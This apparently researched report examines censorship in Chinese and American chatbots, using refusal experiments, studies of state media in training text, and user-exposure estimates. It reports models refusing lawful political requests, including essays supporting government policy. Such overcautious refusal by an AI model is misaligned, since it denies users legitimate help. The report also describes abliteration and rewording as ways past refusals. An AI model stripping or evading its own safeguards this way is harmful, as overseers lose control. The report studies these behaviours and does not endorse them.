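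Liu and colleagues gave all 216 requests, in English, to four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight models. They added 12 non-political requests, such as one for help with a charity book drive. Two AI reviewers coded the answers. Human coders who checked a sample of 480 found a similar gap between China and foreign countries.

### What the Chinese models refused

The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the political requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign country and 28.5% of those about an invented place.

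The models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion, a difference of 27 percentage points. They refused requests opposing the government 15 points more often than requests supporting it. Even when the citizen wanted to organise lawful support for a government policy, the models refused 53.7% of the time. Shielding the government from criticism would not require these refusals, so the result fits the theory that organising itself is the target.

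| Model or group | Refused about China | Refused about a foreign country | Effect of organising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | +27 |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | +15 |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | +43 |

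All four Chinese models refused far more requests about China, but the effect of organising varied greatly among them. Doubao and Qwen accounted for most of the average effect, and DeepSeek showed none. Of the three groups of models, the two small ones (Meta's Llama and an older Qwen) showed the strongest effect of organising, so a strong effect is not limited to the large commercial services.

The non-political requests tested whether the Chinese models tend to refuse organising requests of any kind. Asking for help running a book drive or a tree-planting day, rather than for a piece of writing about one, raised refusals by 8 points. The effect was 19 points larger for political requests, but with only 12 non-political requests and four models, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26 in the test that allows for the small number of models).

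The theory fits the models' treatment of criticism less well, because the social media censors had mostly left criticism alone. The models' 42% refusal rate for criticism that didn't involve organising is an average over all three places, and the rate for China was much higher. The four models refused 248 of the 288 political requests about China. Of those 288 requests, 144 involved organising, so the models must have refused at least 104 of the other 144. Across all three places, they refused 51 requests to write in support of a government. Even if all 51 were about China, the models must have refused at least 53 of the 72 requests to write against Chinese policy, or 74%.

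By the same arithmetic, the models refused at least 32 of the 72 requests to write in *support* of Chinese policy. Models that decline to defend the government's pension reform are avoiding Chinese politics as a subject. This looks more like companies restricting more than the rule requires than like companies carefully copying the state's priorities. Liu and colleagues had expected organising to increase refusals most in requests about China. Based on their totals, its effect there was at most about one point larger than elsewhere, perhaps because the refusal rate for China was already so high that it had little room to rise.

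A user in Chengdu who wants to argue against the reform therefore loses help with writing, as well as statistics and arguments they may not have known. In separate tests in the same paper, persistent rewording often got around refusals, though most people probably wouldn't keep trying.

### The same requests in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models, organising had about the same effect as before, 29 points. The gap between China and foreign countries fell from 62 points to 18, and deflection rose from 2% of answers to 23%.

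Their count of deflections excludes the most obvious kind, answers that only point the user to official channels. They code these as refusals, even if the model never openly declines. The 23% coded as deflections are answers that gave some of the help with heavy qualifications. If these also count as failures to help, the gap between China and foreign countries in the Chinese-language test rises to 32 points, about half the English figure.

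It isn't clear whether this is good news for Chinese speakers. The gap would shrink if the models helped more with Chinese politics when asked in Chinese, but also if they helped less with French or Canadian politics. The coding of the Chinese answers is also preliminary.

In the image tests by Yang and colleagues, the form of the responses changed in a similar way. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese than in English, while reframing was more common in all nine models, by 3 to 26 points. Two of the nine models are foreign, so something about Chinese-language prompts, and perhaps the Chinese text used to train the models, contributes to the change regardless of who made the model.

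When Liu and colleagues asked Doubao in Chinese only to classify the requests, it still refused 61 out of 72 times if the requests were about political organising in China. It never refused to classify the matching requests about other places.

### American models and the comparison by origin

The American models also treated China differently. They refused 22.9% of the requests about China, none about foreign countries and 0.3% about invented places.

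Almost all of these refusals concerned organising. The reported figures imply that the American models refused about two-thirds of the requests to organise opposition in China, nearly a quarter of the requests to organise support there, and hardly any requests to write an opinion. The American models therefore distinguished organising from criticism more sharply than the Chinese models did, although China's rules don't apply to them. One possible reason is the risk to the user, since someone who organises a strike in Wuhan is much more likely to be arrested than someone who organises one in Lyon. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the same risk could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals too.

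Liu and colleagues also made a broad comparison by origin, using 58 political and 58 non-political harmful requests. The political ones asked for help with abuses such as rigging an election or persecuting an ethnic group, so refusing them doesn't suppress dissent. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American models 64.7%. For the non-political requests, the rates were 100% and 94.3%. The extra gap on political requests is

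(88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3) = 18.4 percentage points

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers tried all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. About a quarter of the divisions gave a gap at least as large (p = 0.243), so the result is not statistically significant. The gap also disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refused the fewest political requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused about as often as the Chinese models.

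Eight models are too few to detect a moderate difference, so this doesn't show that origin is irrelevant. Pan and Xu did find a clear difference by origin, but they asked for information about subjects censored in China. Whether Chinese models are more restrictive about politics depends heavily on the kind of political request.

### Why a fixed request is stronger evidence

Suppose that the chance of a refusal is the sum of three things: the model's general caution (*a*), the sensitivity of the topic (*b*) and the effect of setting the request in China (*c*). For the Chinese and foreign versions of one request to one model, the difference is

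(*a* + *b* + *c*) − (*a* + *b*) = *c*

Comparing one model's responses to two versions of a request cancels out the effects of the model's caution and the topic. It also cancels out the effects of the model's size, its maker's budget and its customers' tastes, as long as they affect both versions equally. A comparison between a Chinese and an American model can't remove the effects specific to each model, because they differ between the two.

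Small changes in wording can still alter answers for no good reason. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in a set of medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They recommend comparing the effect of any deliberate change with that of a harmless one. Replacing a foreign city with an invented one is a rough version of that check. It moved the Chinese models' refusal rate by 4.5 points, so sensitivity to wording can't explain a gap of 62 points.

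The effect of organising is less well isolated than the effect of place, because changing the activity means rewriting most of the request rather than a few names. The opinion version also includes a promise to weigh evidence and answer opposing arguments, and this milder tone may account for some of the 27 points.

Even a single name, such as Chengdu, implies a different legal system and a greater danger to protesters. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) showed a similar effect in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. People who read that a country is "a democracy" also change their beliefs about where it is, so their answers don't isolate the effect of democracy. The organising requests describe every action as peaceful and lawful, which should help, but Dafoe and colleagues found that specifying details corrects beliefs only about those details and closely related ones.

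A model might also treat that description as doubtful, because China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982 and requires police permission for demonstrations. Some of the topics also fit China poorly. The country doesn't hold the kind of election that involves redistricting or voter-ID requirements, and a model might decline a request about the Chinese government's policy on either for that reason.

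The comparison places are also limited. All the foreign cities are in democracies, and the invented names sound English. Some of them, such as Springfield and Georgetown, are real American places. Invented names can also carry political associations, as *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found when it tested models on made-up countries. A Qwen model rated "Zhaodong", which sounds Chinese, highest and "Bretherland", which sounds English, lowest. Adding Hanoi, Tehran and an invented Chinese-sounding city to the experiment would help show whether the models react to China in particular or to any country where protest is dangerous.

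### Why the role of the law remains uncertain

Better place names would not show whether Chinese law caused the pattern, because Liu and colleagues varied only the request, and the four Chinese companies were subject to the same rules throughout. Fear of the regulator, ordinary safety training and the models' training text all remain possible causes of the refusals.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the system causes the refusals. The researchers counted a block by a provider's filter as a refusal, so the results for the commercial services combine the model's refusals with the filter's blocks. The two small open-weight models also refused requests about China more often, by about 15 points, which suggests that filters don't fully explain the difference.

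*It's the humans, not the data* offers some evidence that models' bias for or against particular countries comes from post-training, when developers teach a model which answers to prefer, rather than from the text it learned from first. If so, developers' decisions matter more than censored source material, but those decisions apparently differed. Post-training moved the models of three Chinese developers in China's favour, though the shift was statistically significant only for Qwen, and it moved the Yi model from 01.AI, another Chinese company, against China. The study measured how favourably models rate countries, and those ratings may have a different origin from refusals to help a protester.

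The refusals don't closely match the text of the Interim Measures, which doesn't forbid organising lawful support for a government policy or writing an essay in favour of one. A company that fears the regulator might still make its chatbot refuse both kinds of request, in which case the law would have caused refusals it didn't require. But a company worried only about its users' safety or its own reputation could make its chatbot refuse many of the same requests.

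## State influence on models that no value requirement covers

China's Interim Measures do not bind American developers, yet American models refused some requests about China in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Such models can absorb official views from their training text, and a country's speech laws may also affect what they will write about its rulers. Many companies outside China also now build products on Chinese open-weight models, which can carry their developers' political choices abroad.

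### State media in the training text

A government that controls the press can fill the web with its own account of events without regulating chatbots. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether this affects commercial models.

For China, they assembled 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. To compare two documents, they counted how often each five-word sequence occurred in both and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts, *a* and *b*:

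(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 0 if the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 if they are identical. The researchers treated 0.2 or more as a match, because at that level human readers generally suspected copying.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. For pages about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded official websites would still collect most of this material.

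The matches outnumber copies of text from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 12 to 1 when both are searched for in the same way. The paper also reports a ratio of about 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because it counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site, while the matches include text copied anywhere on the web.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media in their models' output. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were most characteristic of the state material, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models supplied nearly the same ending. The models did this for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that both companies trained their models on such material. It doesn't show whether the material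 changed the models' answers about politics. It also doesn't show how much of it the companies used, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be especially likely to memorise.

### Training a model on scripted news

To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues further trained three versions of Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one on scripted news, another on unscripted articles in state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every copy the same English training in answering questions. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the English training.

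After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Some answers shifted a long way, which this figure does not measure. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After retraining on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on unscripted state-controlled news also answered no but described the system as a hybrid, while the version trained on ordinary web pages still answered yes.

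Ordinary Chinese text also made answers more favourable, but by less, so additional training in Chinese doesn't explain the whole effect of the scripted news. The experiment is the paper's best evidence of cause and effect because the researchers controlled the text used to train each copy.

The size of the effect in a commercial model is harder to estimate. Llama 2 was given the scripted articles near the end of its training, and models tend to retain recent material better. Its earlier training data also included so little Chinese that a few thousand articles made up an unusually large share of the Chinese text. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into a far larger collection and then train the model extensively on approved answers. The researchers therefore describe the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism.

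The scripted news also affected answers in other languages, including English. The effect was strongest in Traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and Korean, which share some characters or fragments of text with Simplified Chinese. State media can therefore influence what a model tells people who don't read the language the state publishes in.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, the researchers put 70 prompts about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated the answers into the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which prompt had produced it. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3% of the time. For prompts not about China,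 they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

In a larger test, AI judges found the answer to the Chinese prompt to be the more favourable one in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The more capable model from each company showed the larger gap. Questions about Britain and the United States produced no clear pattern, which suggests that writing in Chinese does not make these models' answers more favourable to governments in general.

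The fifth study used 822 questions from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Answers were again more favourable in Chinese, so the gap is not limited to questions that researchers invented.

A difference between a model's answers in two languages does not show which answer is better. English-language reporting on China is also slanted, and a reply that credits the government with reducing poverty can be both more favourable and more accurate. Chinese writers might also speak well of their country without state pressure.

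### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study addresses part of this problem by comparing countries. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one government has unusual influence over what people publish in that language. The list included Vietnam, Turkey and Thailand but not China or Russia. They gave four models 6,051 prompts about leaders, institutions and political systems, in English and in the national language.

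Where the press was less free, the models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat less favourable in the national language. Patriotism alone can't easily explain this pattern, since writers in countries with a free press, such as Denmark, are presumably patriotic too. The pattern also held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

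The evidence is still a correlation. Several of the countries with the least press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, also have languages with little text online. Government websites may make up a large share of that text because few others publish in those languages. Ordinary writers may also avoid criticising their rulers out of fear, which could produce the same pattern, although that too would be a result of state control.

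The researchers collected the answers for these audits between late 2023 and early 2025, so the models they tested are now old. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, so press freedom statistically accounts for about four-fifths of the variation (0.89² ≈ 0.79). Every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed phrases from state media much more often than the older ones, as expected of larger models, which memorise more text.

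A state can influence foreign chatbots without planning to. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional. They worry that governments that learn of it will have a reason to publish more free text for developers to collect.

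### Requests to criticise foreign governments

State influence may also appear in what a model refuses to write. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the study. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares requests about five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with requests about five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

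The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, to copies of the models running mostly on American servers. For each place, they chose four targets, such as the president or the government as a whole, and asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each. They repeated every request five times. The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones. Calvert (2026) notes in *Chilling Political Dissent* that the rate for China was 45%. The Board also counted neutral or flattering material as a refusal, so its figures include some deflections.

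These averages hide large differences, as the results for eight of the models show.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so American developers can build a capable model that doesn't behave this way. (A separate table in the Board's report gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. The figures in that table agree with the rest of the report if someone swapped the labels of the Gemini and DeepSeek models, which is probably what happened.)

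The overall gap remains without the two DeepSeek models. The eight American models average about 34% for restrictive places and 16% for permissive ones.

The Board estimated that a restrictive legal setting multiplied the odds of a refusal by 8.6 (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1), after allowing for differences between models, places and targets. The interval is so wide partly because the study covers only ten places, which the Board chose deliberately rather than at random. Refusals are probably more likely in restrictive settings, but how much more likely is very uncertain.

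Results for individual leaders are weaker still. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and none of the five against Donald Trump. If the model were equally likely to refuse either request, the chance that five refusals in ten would all fall on one leader is 2 in 252, so the difference is probably real for this wording. But five refusals out of five are also compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 48%. The model refused four of five requests for flyers against Turkey's President Erdoğan and the same number against Taiwan's President Lai, but five repetitions of one sentence are too few to show whether it treats these two leaders differently.

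### Why the models might refuse

The Board says it can't determine the cause. Some answers cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, often mentioned lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, when it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. However, a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes said it could not make protest flyers about any political figure, yet it made all five about Trump.

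The laws don't predict the refusals very well. Taiwan protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer against Erdoğan that the researchers requested. The models may be reacting to how controversial a subject is in their training text, which depends only partly on the law.

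The refusals also do not seem to come from admiration for restrictive governments. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, but often because of the danger. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive places, 133 mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places.

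Concern for the user's safety is therefore a plausible explanation, and the wording of the flyer request makes it more plausible. The prompt began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so it was reasonable to infer that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok or Riyadh. The Board warns that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against China or Saudi Arabia might get less help. That may be true, but the study didn't test requests about a protest in Brisbane, and a model that receives a request this way doesn't normally have the user's location. Refusing the limericks is harder to justify on safety grounds because those requests didn't mention a protest. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers, which also fits the theory that the potential for collective action matters more than criticism.

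Developers may have other motives, including legal risk and access to foreign markets. Most of the companies tell users not to break local laws, and training a model to respect that policy could have the same effect. The Board asks companies to publish the government requests they receive about their models' output, which would help separate a state's pressure from a company's own caution. Publishing these requests would not reveal associations that a model had learned from its training text.

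### Chinese models inside foreign products

The Interim Measures don't cover a company in California that runs Qwen on its own servers for American customers. Such use is now common. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American ones. In February 2026, Chinese models were the basis for 70% of the new adaptations published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

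Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once can use it to serve millions of people. The OpenRouter service records actual use. In one week of August 2026, it processed 34.25 trillion tokens (fragments of text) with Chinese models and 9.17 trillion with American ones, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around for low prices, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

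Chinese models are also popular among researchers. They made up 60.5% of the open-weight models used in AI studies that relied on a single model family, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Many people use Chinese models without knowing it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warns that anyone can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a version of Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

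Few of those exchanges can have much to do with dissent. In ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026), the technology editor Carl Franzen says that business customers are more likely to ask where their order is than to ask about Tiananmen. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) supports him. It tested eight Chinese models on company reports and found 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts, or 0.08%. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi. These refusals inconvenience analysts but conceal little political information. A foreign company that used the same models to summarize news or help with homework would expose its users to more of their political slant.

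### What remains when someone else hosts the model

Running a model outside the Chinese provider's service removes that service's filters, but Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions in the weights remain in every copy. In the financial test, Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its native route, including six about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. The researchers concluded that refusals depend on both the model and how a user accesses it.

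The Oversight Board's study also shows what can remain in a model's weights, because its researchers tested DeepSeek models hosted by American cloud companies and turned off the hosts' optional filters. DeepSeek-R1 refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick did, so a test that counted only refusals would not have distinguished it from these American models. But its opinions about China were very different. In answers about whether Chinese leaders and institutions did a good job or deserved support or protest, DeepSeek-V3 took the government's side all 60 times, and R1 did so in 84% of 56 answers. For Turkey, R1 took the government's side only 2% of the time.

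Frank found censorship in 74% of one downloaded Qwen model's answers to his full set of questions about China. Hosting a model outside China therefore doesn't make it politically neutral, though how much slant remains varies by model.

Owners of a copy can also try to remove the restrictions, as Perplexity did by retraining R1. Abliteration, which takes less computation, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared a recent Qwen model with an abliterated version of it. The original refused to answer 23 of the 27 times it was asked about the events of 1989. The altered version never refused, and it was much more likely to affirm that the army had fired on civilians.

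On Taiwan, abliteration had less effect. The altered model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified Chinese and 0.80 in English. The phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close equivalent appeared in 115 of its 243 longer answers, down from 166. This makes sense because abliteration targets refusals and adds no new information, whereas Perplexity trained its version on new answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly concludes that R1's censorship can be changed but is not a detachable layer over a neutral model.

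Instructions can have a strong effect too. Ko gave the altered Qwen four sentences stating that Taiwan is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction, and its answers moved almost completely to that position in all three forms of writing. The instructions contained many of the answers Ko was testing for, so this shows that the model follows the instructions it is given. A host could probably push it the other way just as easily.

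### Foreign models as a baseline

Model audits often use American models to show how a chatbot would answer without China's rules. Ko's results for Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia, show why this can mislead. Ko gave the models pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan and calculated

P(yes to the statement for Taiwan's position) − P(yes to the statement for Beijing's position)

The average ranges from −1 (complete agreement with Beijing) to +1 (complete agreement with Taiwan's government). Ko's two Chinese versions used the same words and differed only in their characters.

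| | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt (US) | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Qwen (China), unaltered | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Difference | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Qwen is closest to Beijing's position in Simplified Chinese, but the difference between the two models is smallest there because Bolt's answers shift further towards it than Qwen's do. An auditor who tested only in Simplified Chinese would therefore underestimate how far Qwen's answers are from those Bolt gives in English. Poor Simplified Chinese can't explain Bolt's result, because similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no difference between scripts.

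The cause could be the training text. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, Ko found that passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. But Nvidia also lists data generated by Chinese companies' models among its training material, and Ko can't tell how much that contributed. These results come from one model, Bolt, in a heavily compressed version, so other American models may be less affected. Still, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that detected censorship bias in Western models by comparing the same two scripts.

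How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Suppose that state media in the training text adds *m* to the rate of reframing in both Chinese and American models, that a Chinese company's compliance adds *r*, and that the rate would otherwise be *b*. The comparison gives

(*b* + *m* + *r*) − (*b* + *m*) = *r*

This correctly measures what compliance adds, but it leaves out *m* and so understates the state's total influence. In the image tests by Yang and colleagues, the Chinese models reframed 12.9% of their answers and the foreign models 4.0%, a difference of 8.9 points. If state media caused half of the foreign models' reframing, or 2 points, and the same amount in the Chinese models, the state's total contribution would be 10.9 points. If Chinese developers use more state media than American ones do, the subtraction also fails to isolate *r*.

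American models may also influence Chinese ones. The House committees say that major Chinese developers secretly collected answers from American models to train their own. That would make the two groups of models more alike and could hide part of the effect of Chinese rules.

Audits have found large differences between models even with an imperfect baseline. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found R1's answer more favourable to China for 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese. GPT-4o's training text also contained state media, so something else, such as R1's later training or a different mix of text, must account for much of that gap. Small differences are less certain, especially when an audit includes only one or two foreign models and asks its questions only in Simplified Chinese.

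A model trained from scratch without state-coordinated text would make a better baseline, but training a large one would be extremely expensive. Auditors can more easily ask each question in English and in both Chinese scripts, include several foreign models, and check whether the choice of comparison changes their conclusion.

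## How often users miss dissenting views

Model audits measure how chatbots respond when researchers ask about sensitive subjects. How often users miss dissenting views also depends on how many of them ask about those subjects and what they find elsewhere. If a chatbot refuses 80% of an auditor's questions about the 1989 protests, that doesn't mean it has hidden the protests from 80% of its users.

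### Three shares multiplied together

The share of users who ask about a subject and miss the dissenting view of it is

*a* × *w* × *n*

Here *a* is the share of users who ask a question whose full answer would include a dissenting view. Of those users, *w* is the share whose answer withholds the view by refusal, deflection or reframing. Of the users who get such an answer, *n* is the share who don't find the view elsewhere. Someone who already knew the view counts as having found it.

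Suppose that 10% of 1,000 users ask such a question, that the chatbot withholds the dissenting view from 60% of them, and that 70% of those don't find it elsewhere. These numbers are invented for illustration. Of the 100 users who ask, 60 get an incomplete answer and 42 never come across the view. The table shows the results of changing one number at a time.

| Illustrative case | Ask (*a*) | View withheld (*w*) | Not found elsewhere (*n*) | Users out of 1,000 who miss the view |
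|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 70% | 42 |
| Few users ask | 1% | 60% | 70% | 4 |
| Many users ask | 30% | 60% | 70% | 126 |
| Milder chatbot | 10% | 20% | 70% | 14 |
| Stricter chatbot | 10% | 90% | 70% | 63 |
| Most find it elsewhere | 10% | 60% | 20% | 12 |
| Nobody finds it elsewhere | 10% | 60% | 100% | 60 |

An audit provides evidence only about *w*, the rate at which a chatbot withholds a dissenting view from users who ask. That evidence is rough because auditors, unlike users, choose questions for their sensitivity. A strict chatbot can also cause fewer users to miss the view than a mild one. If a chatbot withholds the view from 90% of users who ask, but only 1% ask, about 6 in 1,000 users miss it. If another withholds it from 20%, but 30% ask, 42 in 1,000 miss it.

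The inputs depend on each other. Pan and Xu suspect that many users who ask already know the answer and are only testing the system. If that is true of 80 of the 100 users who ask, *n* is at most about 20%, and no more than 12 users miss the view.

A chatbot without a value requirement also leaves things out, so the requirement isn't responsible for every omission. If such a chatbot would have omitted the view for 10 of the 100 users, the requirement accounts for 50 of the 60 incomplete answers and about 35 of the 42 users who miss the view.

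The formula is least reliable for people who would have come across a view without looking for it. Before China blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia in May 2015, mainland readers were much more likely to find its pages on politics and history by chance, for example through the homepage, than by searching for them. Chatbots can also inform people by chance. A tourist who asks for a short history of central Beijing might or might not get a sentence about 1989. To include such cases, *a* must cover every question the view is relevant to, and most of those questions are too ordinary to appear in an audit.

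### Who uses chatbots in China, and for what

Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that surveys internet use, counted more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, over half the population. CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) gave a count of 602 million six months earlier. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which 89% of online adults in China used AI tools. Much of the difference may be because the commercial survey left out people who are offline and asked about a whole year, whereas CNNIC asks about the past six months.

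A few companies serve most of these people. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to TechNode (2026). ByteDance's decisions about what Doubao may output therefore affect more people than any other provider's.

It is much harder to find out how many users ask about politics. CNNIC reports that 76% use generative AI to answer questions. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) adds that 48% use it for images or video, 38% for text, and 36% for work such as summaries and presentations. CNNIC also has categories for everyday assistance, entertainment and coding, but none for politics or news. Its figure for answering questions doesn't separate political topics such as Taiwan from subjects such as algebra.

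Users' ages and occupations are weak evidence of how often they miss dissenting views. In December 2025, 26% of users were under 20, and students were the largest occupational group, at 30%. Much of their use is probably homework, which rarely involves dissent. But a teenager with a history assignment may be one of the uninformed users Pan and Xu worry about.

### How often politics comes up

The best figures on political conversations come from the United States. According to Anthropic figures quoted in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report similar figures from a chatbot they built for about 3,200 American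 voters. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

Politics was therefore a small part of chatbot use even in the weeks before a national election. The American figures don't show whether the Chinese share is higher or lower. It could be lower because people fear the consequences of asking or have less interest in elections they can't influence, or higher because a chatbot may feel safer than a public forum.

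A share of conversations is also not a share of users. TechNode reports that people who use China's AI apps do so 92.7 times a month on average. Suppose that each use is one conversation and that one conversation in 1,000 raises a sensitive subject. A thousand users would then have about 93 such conversations a month. If every conversation were equally likely to be one of them, the share of users who had at least one would be

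1 − 0.999^92.7 ≈ 8.9%

But if ten enthusiasts had all 93 conversations, the share would be 1%. The number of people who miss a view differs ninefold between these cases, and usage statistics that count only conversations can't distinguish them.

Even a chatbot instructed to raise a subject often has no opportunity to do so. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue against each participant's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. They chose this subject because it relates to jobs and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, they added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. After eight weeks, 40% of the participants had still never encountered universal basic income in their conversations.

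Many people in China could go for months without receiving a slanted answer about Taiwan. But a value requirement covers hundreds of subjects, so more users will encounter a restriction on at least one of them than on any particular one.

### Search engines and foreign chatbots

Whether users find dissenting views outside chatbots depends partly on whether they still look elsewhere. CNNIC counted 878 million search engine users in December 2024 and 782 million a year later, a fall from 79% to 70% of internet users. It attributes the fall partly to AI products that answer questions directly instead of listing links.

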